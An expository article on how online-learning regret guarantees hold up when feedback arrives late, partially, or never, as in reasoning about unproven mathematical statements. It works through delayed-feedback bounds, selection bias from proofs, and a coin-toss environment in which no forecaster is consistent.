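# Learning from proofs instead of revealed outcomes in logical uncertainty

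## What does online learning assume, and what does a reasoner about mathematics get instead?

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies prediction in rounds. In each round, a learner makes a prediction, finds out what happened, and suffers a loss that depends on how far off the prediction was. The usual example is weather forecasting. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain for Tuesday knows by Tuesday night whether it rained, and can use that to forecast Wednesday's weather.

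Suppose a reasoner must give, on day n, a probability that the $10^n$-th digit of pi is a 7. The first few days are easy, since anyone can look up the tenth or hundredth digit. By day 30, the digit is so far out that nobody has computed it. A probability of 10 percent looks sensible, but no answer arrives to check it against. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, use this sequence as an example of a problem that the standard setting fails to capture, because the wait between prediction and answer keeps growing. They also think a learner should be able to do well on it. But it is hard to define "well" here, because the usual way of grading a weather forecaster relies on seeing the outcome soon after each forecast.

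### The protocol

The textbook version of the setting comes from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, who describe it as a repeated game between a forecaster and an environment. Alongside the learner there are N experts. An expert is any rule that turns past feedback into predictions: a physical model, a rule of thumb, a program whose workings the learner does not understand. Round t goes like this:

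1. The environment fixes an outcome $y_t$, and each expert i announces a prediction $f_{i,t}$.
2. The learner, having seen the experts' advice, announces a prediction $p_t$.
3. The environment reveals $y_t$.
4. The learner suffers the loss $\ell(p_t, y_t)$, and each expert suffers the loss $\ell(f_{i,t}, y_t)$.

For a yes-or-no question, the outcome is 1 or 0, the prediction is a probability, and the loss might be the squared difference between them.

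Nothing in the protocol says where the outcomes come from. They may follow a pattern, or an adversary who watches the learner may pick them to do damage. That generality has a price, because without a probabilistic model of the outcomes there is no obvious baseline for a good performance. The experts supply one. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best expert, chosen in hindsight:

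$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(p_t, y_t) - \min_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f_{i,t}, y_t).$$

A learner is *consistent* if its expected regret per round, $\mathbb{E}[R_T]/T$, goes to zero as T grows. A consistent learner may still predict badly if all the experts are bad, but it cannot keep losing to any of them by a fixed margin per round.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi begin with a simple case in which every prediction is 0 or 1 and some expert is never wrong, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner follows the majority of the experts who have made no mistakes so far, and after each round it removes any that erred. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts were wrong too, so each mistake at least halves the list. With 1,024 experts, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however long the game lasts. If no expert is perfect, this rule could eventually remove them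 all, so the learner instead multiplies an expert's weight by some factor below 1 after each error. Under either rule, the learner needs to see the outcome before it can remove an expert or reduce its weight.

### The exponential-weights guarantee

The refined version of this idea is exponential weighting. Write $L_{i,t}$ for expert i's total loss through round t. In round t the learner gives expert i the weight $w_{i,t-1} = e^{-\eta L_{i,t-1}}$, where the learning rate η is a positive number that sets how fast weight drains away from losing experts, and predicts the weighted average of the experts' advice. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the loss function is convex in the prediction, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that for every sequence of outcomes

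$$R_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{T\eta}{8},$$

and the choice $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ turns the right-hand side into $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. They also show that no learner can improve on this bound in general. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds it comes to about 34 units of loss, or 0.034 per round. With 100,000 rounds it is about 339 units, or 0.0034 per round. So the learner is consistent, and the number of experts hardly matters, since it enters only through a logarithm.

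That choice of η requires knowing T in advance, which doesn't suit a reasoner that runs indefinitely. A learning rate that shrinks over time avoids this requirement. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, gives a short proof that $\eta_t = \sqrt{4 \ln N / t}$ keeps regret below $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ at every T. This bound is only √2 times the fixed-horizon bound.

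The proof of the fixed-rate bound is worth going through, because it shows exactly what the learner has to be told. Let $W_t = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$ be the total weight after round t, so that $W_0 = N$. The total is never less than the weight of the best expert alone, which gives

$$\ln \frac{W_T}{W_0} \ge -\eta \min_i L_{i,T} - \ln N.$$

In the other direction, a single round changes the total by

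$$\ln \frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \ln \sum_i \frac{w_{i,t-1}}{W_{t-1}}\, e^{-\eta\, \ell(f_{i,t},\, y_t)} \le -\eta\, \ell(p_t, y_t) + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

That inequality follows from two facts. First, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the average of an exponential, shows that the logarithm is at most −η times the experts' weighted average loss, plus η²/8. Second, the loss is convex, so the loss of the averaged prediction $p_t$ is at most the experts' weighted average loss. Summing over the T rounds, comparing the result with the lower bound and dividing by η gives the theorem.

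The convexity step works only because $p_t$ is the average of the advice under these weights, and each weight includes a factor for that expert's loss in every earlier round. If the learner never sees $y_5$, it cannot compute the factor $e^{-\eta\, \ell(f_{i,5},\, y_5)}$ for any expert, so from round 6 on it averages the advice with different weights. The inequalities about $W_t$ still hold, but they no longer bound the learner's loss.

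Later restatements also require the learner to see the losses of all N experts in each round. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) does so while allowing losses up to some L in place of 1, which multiplies the second term of the bound by L². *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls the small regret of exponential weights "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning" and stresses that the learner observes the entire loss function after the round, a warning for readers who come from bandit problems, where a learner sees only the loss of the option it picked. Weaker feedback is an established subject, and the foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) describes one of its aims as finding the best possible regret rate for a given feedback structure. But a bandit learner still learns something immediately in every round.

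### Uncertainty about what follows from what

Someone reasoning about the digits of pi is uncertain in a different way from someone waiting for rain. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows which program the computer runs may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, and they can only find out by looking at the coin. Or they may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which they could work out by thinking alone but have not. This second kind of uncertainty is called *logical uncertainty*, which LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* describes as uncertainty about computations.

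People easily assign probabilities to mathematical facts they haven't worked out. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that most of us would give a probability of about 1/10 to each possible value of the $10^{100}$-th digit of pi, although the digit is a fixed fact and nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly distributed in the long run. A mathematician asked whether some huge number $N$ is prime, who has not yet tried any divisors, will give a probability of about $1/\ln N$, or about 1/230 for a number near $10^{100}$.

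Ordinary probability theory does not allow such answers. Under one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that B is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies B, so, as Garrabrant and colleagues observe, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. An example on LessWrong gives probability one half to the googolth digit being odd and one half to its being even. One of the two claims is false, and a false mathematical claim implies anything, including that the person betting on it wins a billion dollars. By that reasoning, the bet is worth 500 million dollars. Probability theory avoids such results only by assuming *logical omniscience*, which means that the reasoner already knows every consequence of what it believes. Without that assumption, the reasoner has to learn the consequences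 bit by bit from some source.

A reasoner about mathematics gets proofs instead of revealed outcomes. A *theory* is a set of axioms, and the standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. Its language can encode statements about the digits of pi or about what a given program prints. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. A sentence is *decidable* if the theory proves or refutes it, and *undecidable* otherwise.

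Garrabrant and colleagues model the arrival of proofs as a *deductive process*, a computable procedure that outputs a finite set of proved sentences each day and never takes one back. They suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their main example, the process outputs on day n all theorems of Peano arithmetic provable in at most n characters. A computer can do this by writing out every string of up to n characters, of which there are finitely many, and keeping the valid proofs. This is far too slow to be practical, but every theorem eventually appears, so one whose shortest proof has 5,000 characters appears on day 5,000.

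A sentence is *settled* once the proofs found so far determine whether it is true, even if the sentence itself has not yet appeared. If the process outputs "A or B" on day 40 and "not A" on day 60, then B is settled on day 60.

The deductive process replaces step 3 of the protocol. The experts and the learner can still announce their probabilities. But which sentences the process outputs on day n depends on the lengths of proofs, not on what anyone predicted that day.

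### Late, partial and absent feedback

*Late feedback* is the problem with predicting digits of pi. Suppose the shortest proof about the $10^n$-th digit takes $10^n$ characters, roughly the length of a long calculation written out. The prediction made on day 3 then gets its answer on day 1,000, and the prediction made on day 6 gets its answer on day one million. By then the reasoner has made a million predictions and has only six answers to learn from. Research on delayed feedback before 2016 mostly assumed a limit on the delay, but here the delay grows without limit. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor also have more practical cases in mind, such as predicting where a ball will come to rest in a large physics simulation after watching many small ones. In such cases, the learner always has to predict computations that take more work than the ones it trains on.

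A proof gives *partial feedback* when it settles a combination of sentences without settling any of them individually. For example, suppose four experts each assign probabilities to two sentences, A and B. The table shows each expert's total squared loss in the four conceivable cases.

| Expert's probabilities for A and B | Only A true | Only B true | Both true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
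| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Now a proof of "A or B" eliminates the last column. No expert's loss is known yet, so the exponential-weights learner can't update its weights, and the first two experts keep the same relative weight. But the expert who said 0.5 and 0.5 now beats the expert who said 0.1 and 0.1 in every remaining case. The protocol's definition of regret doesn't account for this. Logical inductors do, because they value bets in every case that the proofs have not yet excluded. The losses can also stay unknown permanently. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two sentences, A and B, where Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trivial example is an undecidable sentence A with "not A" as B.

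With *absent feedback*, the answer never comes. The classic undecidable sentence is the arithmetical statement that Peano arithmetic is free of contradiction. Gödel showed that if the theory is free of contradiction, it cannot prove this sentence. The theory also cannot refute the sentence as long as it proves no false statements about numbers, which hardly any mathematician doubts. A reasoner could assign the sentence a probability every day forever, and no one could ever compute its loss. The model of Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor explicitly allows for outcomes that are never observed.

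### Why waiting does not tell late from absent

It would help the reasoner to know which sentences will never be proved or disproved, because it could then leave them out when scoring its predictions. The halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops, shows why it cannot know this.

If a program halts, running it for long enough will show this, and the record of the run can be turned into a proof in Peano arithmetic that it halts. So the deductive process eventually outputs every true sentence of the form "program p halts". But a program that hasn't halted after a billion steps may still halt at the next one, so running a program without seeing it halt never confirms that it runs forever. Halting is therefore *semi-decidable*, which means that a procedure exists that confirms every "yes" in finite time but may go on forever when the answer is "no".

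Some of the "no" answers have proofs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to repeat itself never halts. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove all the "no" answers. If it could, we could solve the halting problem for any program p by running p while searching through all proofs, until either p halted or we found a proof that it never halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no such general method exists.

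A similar argument shows that no program can sort all sentences into decidable and undecidable. If such a program existed, we could run it on the sentence "p halts". If it answered "decidable", we could search the proofs until we found one that settled the sentence. If it answered "undecidable", we would know that p never halts, because if p halted, there would be a proof that it does. Either way we would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So when a sentence is still unanswered on a given day, the reasoner has no general method for telling whether its proof is too long for that day's output or no proof exists.

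Prediction is still worthwhile. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor concede that nobody can predict arbitrary computations, citing the string of bits that records which programs halt. They then interleave that string with the question about the $10^n$-th digits of pi. They argue that a good predictor should identify the pi questions as an orderly subsequence, answer with near certainty when it has the resources to compute the digit, and assign a probability of about 10 percent otherwise. Its failure on the halting bits should not count against it on the pi questions, but total regret combines its performance on all the bits.

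### True and provable

In the weather protocol, the forecaster sees the outcome that determines the loss. In mathematics, the loss depends on whether a sentence is true, but the deductive process outputs only what is provable. The truth of a sentence about numbers depends on the numbers, and its provability also depends on the axioms. If the axioms are sound, every provable sentence is true, but some true sentences are not provable.

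An example in Garrabrant and colleagues has both kinds of sentence. A program, prg, takes a number as input, runs for a very long time on large inputs, and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. For each particular n, the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is provable, because one can run the program on n and write down what happens. The deductive process outputs these sentences one after another, increasingly late. It never outputs the general sentence, "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2", which is just as true as its instances. An expert who gave the general sentence probability 0.99 deserves a better score than one who gave it 0.01, but there will never be a proof to score them by.

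Regret on the settled sentences alone is a reasonable measure if the other answers are missing at random. Answers about halting are not, because every program that halts can be proved to halt, while many that run forever cannot be proved to do so. Suppose that of 100 programs, 40 halt, 10 provably run forever, and 50 run forever without any proof of it. One expert always gives "halts" probability 1, and another always gives it 0.4. Over all 100 programs, the first expert's total squared error is 60 and the second's is 24. Over the 50 that proofs eventually settle, the totals are 10 and 16. A learner that ranks the experts by recorded loss will come to trust the first, which is less accurate, and no later proof will correct the ranking because the other 50 cases have no proofs.

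## How much of the regret guarantee survives when outcomes are late, hidden or missing?

A single missing outcome breaks the proof of the exponential-weights bound, but researchers have repaired the proof for many kinds of delay. The repaired bounds get worse when the learner is waiting for the outcomes of more predictions.

### Learners that take turns

Suppose every outcome arrives d rounds late, so that the outcome of round t arrives at the end of round t + d. Weinberger and Ordentlich, in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (2002), divide the rounds among d + 1 separate copies of an ordinary learner. With a delay of two rounds, the first copy predicts in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second in rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the third in rounds 3, 6, 9 and so on. The outcome of round 1 arrives at the end of round 3, so the first copy has it before predicting in round 4. Each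 copy therefore plays a shorter game in which no outcome is late.

Each copy plays T/(d + 1) rounds, and by the bound for immediate feedback its regret is at most $\sqrt{T \ln N / (2(d+1))}$. The regret of the whole is at most the sum of the copies' regrets, because each copy competes with the best expert for its own rounds, and no single expert can beat all of those at once. Adding up gives

$$R_T \le (d+1)\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2(d+1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\,T \ln N}{2}}.$$

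With 10,000 rounds and ten experts, the regret bound is about 107 when no outcomes are late. With d = 99 it is ten times that, about 1,073, or 0.107 per round. With d = 9,999 it is about 10,730, which guarantees nothing, because a learner that gets every round completely wrong loses only 10,000. Each of the 10,000 copies then predicts once and never gets to use an answer.

Weinberger and Ordentlich show that no method has lower worst-case regret than taking turns. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) indicate why in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*. An adversary can repeat each outcome for d + 1 rounds. Because of the delay, the learner has to make all d + 1 predictions before it sees the first of these outcomes. In effect it plays only T/(d + 1) rounds, with losses d + 1 times as large.

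### Delays of different lengths

Joulani and colleagues extend the method to delays that vary. Their algorithm keeps a pool of copies, and in each round it uses one that is not waiting for an outcome. If all of them are waiting, it creates a new one. It therefore ends up with G + 1 copies, where G is the largest number of outcomes outstanding at any one time. If the ordinary learner's regret over n rounds is at most f(n), then the regret of the pool is at most

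$$(G+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{T}{G+1}\right).$$

If delays are drawn independently from one distribution with a finite average, G stays fairly close to that average, even if single delays are arbitrarily long. For an average delay of 99 rounds, the formula of Joulani and colleagues allows for about 180 copies over 10,000 rounds, and the regret bound with ten experts is about 1,440. Joulani and colleagues' theorem covers delays of any length, although Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor describe the work as assuming bounded delays. The theorem is only useful if G grows more slowly than T.

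Delay adds much less regret in a *stochastic* problem, where the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. One answer is then as informative as another, so the learner can queue the answers as they arrive and use the next one, without waiting for a particular round. Suppose a learner chooses between two options whose average rewards differ by 0.1, and no delay exceeds 99 rounds. The delay then adds at most 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 to the regret, however long the game lasts. Against an adversary, the same delay raised the bound by 966 over 10,000 rounds, and the increase keeps growing with more rounds. Joulani and colleagues conclude that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems and only adds to it in stochastic ones, though they had matching lower bounds only for learners that see every expert's loss.

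Separate copies also waste data. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, object that each copy learns from only some of the outcomes and that the copies never interact. They run a single exponential-weights learner on whatever losses have arrived and compare it with an imaginary twin that gets every loss on time. If m losses are outstanding in some round, the two learners' weights differ slightly, and their losses in that round differ by at most ηm/4. Adding up the outstanding losses over all rounds gives the total delay D, because an outcome that is five rounds late is outstanding in five rounds. So the usual bound gains one term:

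$$R_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} + \frac{\eta D}{4}.$$

With the best η, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{(T/2 + D)\ln N}$. For a constant delay of 99 this is about 1,510, worse than the copies' 1,073. The bound can be much better when only some outcomes are late.

A bound of this kind had existed since 2015. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) credits Quanrud and Khashabi (2015), in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, with first showing that regret can scale with the sum of unequal delays. They left two standard algorithms almost unchanged and revised the analysis. One of the algorithms is online gradient descent, which moves its prediction a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss. When a step is late, it was calculated for an earlier prediction, which other steps have since moved. Quanrud and Khashabi count these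 intervening steps and show that they number at most twice the sum of the delays. The resulting regret is of order √D, where D is the sum of the delays and an outcome that arrives on time counts as a delay of 1. The learner doesn't need to know D beforehand, since it can count the outstanding outcomes as it goes and adjust its learning rate.

If a few outcomes are extremely late, ignoring them may be best. Thune and colleagues introduced this technique, called *skipping*, in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (2019). Each skipped round adds at most one unit of regret, and its delay no longer counts. Suppose that the first 100 of 10,000 outcomes are each 1,000 rounds late and the rest arrive on time. With ten experts, the regret bound is about 1,078 for the pool of copies, because 100 outcomes are outstanding at once, and about 492 for the single learner. Skipping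 the late rounds adds 100 to the bound of about 107 for the remaining 9,900 rounds, for a total of about 207.

The original skipping procedure needed to know each delay when choosing an action, as *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (2019) points out. Later versions adapt to delays as they occur. For bandit problems, *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) proves a lower bound that matches the regret skipping achieves against an adversary.

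### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, achieve regret of order √D + √T for convex losses, without advance knowledge of the delays or of T. Known lower bounds have the same order. If the loss is *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the regret is of order min(G ln T, √D) + ln T. Squared error is an example when the learner competes with the best constant probability. With skipping, the delay term becomes

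$$\min_{Q}\left( |Q| + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{t \notin Q} d_t} \right),$$

where Q is the set of skipped rounds and $d_t$ is the delay of round t.

That paper's new results are for bandit feedback, where the regret is of order √D + T^(3/4)√k and k is the number of dimensions of the prediction. One of the best earlier bounds had a delay term of order (TD)^(1/3), which is larger than √D whenever D is smaller than T². Partial feedback therefore worsens the learning term but leaves the delay term at √D. For a choice among K options, *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives √(TK) + √D as the optimal order of regret against an adversary. In the stochastic case, the extra regret depends on the number of missing observations and does not grow with T.

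The longest delay still matters in some harder problems. In a *contextual* bandit problem, the learner sees a description of the situation before it chooses, and it may use a regression routine to predict each option's loss. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2025) gives a regret bound with a delay term that grows with √(d_max D), where d_max is the longest delay, but its authors suspect that the factor √d_max is unnecessary. They also assume that the regression routine is stable, and they prove that regret proportional to T is unavoidable without some further condition on the routine.

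*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) bounds regret on every stretch of rounds, so good early predictions cannot make up for bad later ones. The only delay in the bound's main term is the total delay within the stretch. A smaller term depends on the longest delay of any round up to the start of the stretch, so one question left open on day 3 can loosen the bound for every later stretch.

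Ryabchenko and colleagues assume that an adversary fixes all losses and delays before the game begins. Proofs satisfy this assumption as long as the sentences are not about the learner's own predictions. They also assume that no delay extends beyond round T, but this still allows for answers that never come. An outcome that arrives after the last prediction cannot influence any prediction, so the learner can treat a missing answer as one that arrives in round T. Under all these bounds, regret per round goes to zero only if the total delay grows more slowly than T².

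### Delays that keep growing

Suppose now that outcome n arrives at time 2n. In round t, the learner is still waiting for about half of the outcomes so far, which is t/2 of them. The total delay is the sum of these numbers over all rounds:

$$D \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{2} + \dots + \frac{T}{2} \approx \frac{T^2}{4}.$$

The single learner's bound $\sqrt{(T/2 + D)\ln N}$ is then close to $(T/2)\sqrt{\ln N}$, which grows in proportion to T. With ten experts, it is about 0.76 per round after either 10,000 or a million rounds. The pool of copies has the same bound, since about T/2 outcomes are outstanding at the end. Skipping doesn't help either, because too many rounds have long delays. The learner must skip a fixed share of all rounds or keep so many long delays that their sum still grows like T².

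This case is mild compared with the question about the $10^n$-th digit of pi. For that question, the learner has only four answers after 10,000 days, the total delay is close to T²/2, and the regret bound with ten experts is about 1.07 per round, which is too large to guarantee anything.

Outcomes that never arrive have a similar effect, even if they are a minority. Suppose that every tenth question is never answered and the other answers arrive immediately. Over 10,000 rounds, the total delay is about 5 million and the bound is about 0.34 per round. Skipping the 1,000 unanswered rounds reduces the bound to about 0.11, and over longer games it falls towards 0.1 but not below it. The remaining 0.1 reflects a real risk, because two experts may agree on every question that gets answered while one says yes to all the others and the other says no. If the unanswered questions all have the same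 true answer, one expert is right about all of them, and the learner cannot find out which.

An upper bound that grows in proportion to T doesn't prove that regret grows that fast, but Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor describe an environment with growing delays in which no learner is consistent. One response is to change the measure of success. *No Weighted-Regret Learning* (2021) gives later rounds less weight and shows that two standard bandit algorithms can make the weighted regret vanish even when the delay in round t grows like t log t. However, the guarantee covers later predictions less and less. With weights of 1/t, for example, the first 100 rounds count for about as much as the next 9,900, and in a sequence of ever harder computations those first 100 are the easiest.

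### Outcomes that the learner sees only sometimes

Learning theory also has methods for outcomes that stay hidden. In *label-efficient prediction*, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi treat in their textbook, the learner can ask for the outcome of a round but can afford only a limited number of questions. The standard method is to toss a biased coin in every round and to ask with probability ε. If the learner asks, it divides each expert's loss by ε, and otherwise it records a loss of zero. An expert whose true loss is $\ell$ then has an average recorded loss of

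$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{\ell}{\varepsilon} + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0 = \ell.$$

Exponential weights can therefore run on the recorded losses. These are less steady than the real ones, since most are zero and a few are large, and the expected regret bound becomes ln N/η + ηT/(2ε). If m = εT is the expected number of questions, the best η gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le T\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{m}}.$$

With 10,000 rounds, ten experts and 1,000 requests to see an outcome, the regret bound is about 679, or 0.068 per round. So a learner can do without nine tenths of the outcomes if it chooses at random which ones to see.

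If each question adds one unit of loss, the learner has to balance the m units added by asking m questions against the regret from asking too few. The two are of similar size when m is of order T^(2/3), and their sum is then of that order too. In the example, the sum is smallest, at about 1,460, when the learner asks about 486 questions.

*Apple tasting* is a problem with one-sided feedback. A grocer must either sell or taste each apple. Tasting shows whether the apple is rotten but wastes it if it is good, while selling gives no feedback and loses a customer if the apple is rotten. Regret of order √T is possible because tasting is sometimes the right action anyway, so some of the information comes without extra loss.

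Both problems are cases of *partial monitoring*. In the formulation that Joulani and colleagues use, the learner knows two functions. One gives the reward for each combination of prediction and outcome, and the other gives the signal that the learner receives. The learner may never see the outcome or the reward itself. For games with finitely many predictions and outcomes, theorists have classified the achievable regret. Leaving aside games in which one action is always best, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows in one of three ways:

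| How the learner can compare two competing actions | Growth of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By taking actions that are themselves competitive | √T | Apple tasting |
| Only by taking an action that is never the best | T^(2/3) | Asking for outcomes at a fee |
| No action provides the information | T | A signal that is always the same |

The theorem about the pool of copies also covers feedback that is both late and hidden. If regret grows like T^(2/3), a delay of 99 rounds multiplies it by the cube root of 100, about 4.6. The bound of 1,460 for questions at a fee then rises to about 6,770 out of a possible 10,000.

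Proofs can put a learner in the bottom row of the table. Suppose that each day brings a new pair of sentences, A and B, and that the only proof about them is a proof of "A or B". The experts are again the one who gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 and the one who gives the reverse. Suppose also that either A is true and B is false every day, or B is true and A is false every day. The better expert then loses only 0.02 per day. The learner receives the same proofs in both cases, so it makes the same predictions. For any predictions it makes, its losses in the two cases add up to at least 1 per day, so in one case it loses at least 0.5 per day on average. Its regret in that case is at least 0.48 per day on average, and no other predictions would have produced a more informative proof.

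Running a program can confirm that it halts but not that it runs forever. This one-sided feedback resembles apple tasting, except that a grocer who tastes an apple learns whether it is good or rotten.

### Which sentences get settled

In label-efficient prediction, a coin flip determines which outcomes are revealed, so the visible outcomes are a fair sample. A deductive process doesn't select sentences at random, and the length of a proof may depend on whether the sentence is true. The less accurate expert can then score better on the settled sentences, as in the earlier example of 100 programs.

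If the learner only watches programs run, the bias is complete, because the only answer it can ever see is "halts". Suppose that 600 of 1,000 programs halt and 400 run forever. On the 600 that halt, an expert who always gives "halts" probability 1 has a total squared loss of 0, and one who always gives it 0.6 has a loss of 96. On all 1,000 programs, their losses are 400 and 240, so the second expert is better. But an exponential-weights learner tuned for two experts and 1,000 rounds sees only the 600 answers, and ends up giving the first expert about 1,270 times the weight of the second.

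Random sampling would correct this if the learner got an answer for every sampled program. Among 100 programs picked at random, about 60 halt and 40 do not. Multiplying the experts' losses on these by ten gives the correct totals, 400 and 240. But when the learner runs the 100 programs, about 60 halt and the other 40 just keep running, so choosing which questions to ask doesn't give it control over which ones get answered.

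Proofs that programs run forever reduce the bias but don't remove it. Suppose such proofs exist for 250 of the 400 programs that run forever. If the learner knew this proportion, it could count each of the 250 as 1.6 programs and recover the total of 400. But to know the proportion, it would have to know how many of the 150 unresolved programs will never halt, which is what it is trying to estimate. It would also have to assume that the experts do equally well on programs with and without such proofs. For any single program with no proof, the chance of an answer is zero, so dividing by ε fails.

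Without some such assumption, the learner can only work out a range for each expert's total loss. If only the 600 programs that have halted are settled, the expert who always says 1 has a total loss between 0 and 400, depending on the other 400 programs, and the expert who says 0.6 has a total loss between 160 and 240. The first expert is better if more than 200 of the unsettled programs eventually halt, and worse if fewer than 200 do.

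The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A computer search for counterexamples can refute a claim about all numbers but cannot prove one, so every such claim that a search settles is false.

This also undermines the result that delay adds only a small term to the regret in stochastic problems. For that result, Joulani and colleagues assume that delays are independent of outcomes, so the answers in the queue are a random reordering of all the answers. With programs, the queue contains only "halts". *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) drops this assumption for a bandit problem. Its model draws each reward together with its delay, so bad results may take longer to arrive, and it allows infinite delays. But it still draws every pair from the same distribution, whereas the sentences a reasoner faces may become steadily harder.

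With the digits of pi, by contrast, a learner has seen only four answers after 10,000 days, but it has no reason to think that they are biased. Computing the $10^n$-th digit takes the same time whether the digit is a 3 or a 7, and as far as anyone knows, the early digits are typical of the later ones.

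## Why can the best possible forecaster have large regret when delays keep growing?

The bounds for growing delays were too large to guarantee anything, but a cleverer learner might still have done better than they suggest. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that in some environments no learner can. They build one such environment from fair coin tosses, where the best possible forecast gives each side an even chance. A forecaster who predicts this still repeatedly falls behind a rival by a fixed share of the number of rounds, and so does every other forecaster.

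### The repeated coin

The environment tosses fair coins one after another. The forecaster predicts the first result once, the second ten times and the third 100 times. In general, the k-th coin takes up a block of $10^{k-1}$ rounds, with one prediction per round. The forecaster learns nothing about a coin until its block is over. In the lower bound for a constant delay of d rounds, the adversary also repeated each outcome, but always d + 1 times, whereas here the number of repetitions grows tenfold with every coin.

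A prediction $p$ is a probability of heads. Its loss is the squared error, $(1-p)^2$ if the coin lands heads and $p^2$ if it lands tails. One of the three experts always predicts 0.5. The other two are gamblers. "Always heads" predicts 1 in every round, and "always tails" predicts 0.

Under the paper's formal definition, the forecaster waits even longer for outcomes than the paper's description in words implies. By round 1,112, it has seen only the first four outcomes, which belong to two coins. The argument still works if the forecaster learns each result as soon as the block ends.

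### Every forecaster falls behind

In any round, a forecaster's prediction p may depend on earlier coins but not on the current one, which lands heads with probability 1/2. Its expected loss in that round is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Only p = 0.5 minimizes the expected loss, so the expert who always predicts 0.5 is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning no forecaster with the same information has a lower expected loss. Let $T_k = 1 + 10 + \dots + 10^{k-1} = (10^k - 1)/9$ be the number of rounds through the end of the k-th block. Over these rounds, every forecaster has an expected total loss of at least $T_k/4$.

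One of the two gamblers was right about coin k and lost nothing in the whole of its block. That block's share of all rounds so far is

$$\frac{10^{k-1}}{T_k} = \frac{9 \cdot 10^{k-1}}{10^k - 1} > \frac{9}{10}.$$

Even if this gambler was wrong about every earlier coin, its total loss is below $T_k/10$. This is true of one gambler or the other however the coins land, so the best expert's loss is always below $T_k/10$, and

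$$\mathbb{E}[R_{T_k}] \ge \frac{T_k}{4} - \frac{T_k}{10} = 0.15\, T_k.$$

The inequality holds at the end of every block, so expected regret per round cannot go to zero. Therefore no forecaster is consistent, even one that knows exactly how the environment works.

| Coin | Rounds in its block | Rounds so far | Lowest expected loss of any forecaster | Highest possible loss of the gambler who was right about this coin | Expected regret per round, at least |
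|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 2.75 | 1 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 100 | 111 | 27.75 | 11 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,111 | 277.75 | 111 | 0.150 |

The table shows the worst case, in which the successful gambler was wrong in every earlier round. On average, that gambler was wrong in only half of them, so the expected regret of the constant 0.5 forecaster is exactly $T_k/4 - T_{k-1}/2$, or about 0.20 per round from the second coin on.

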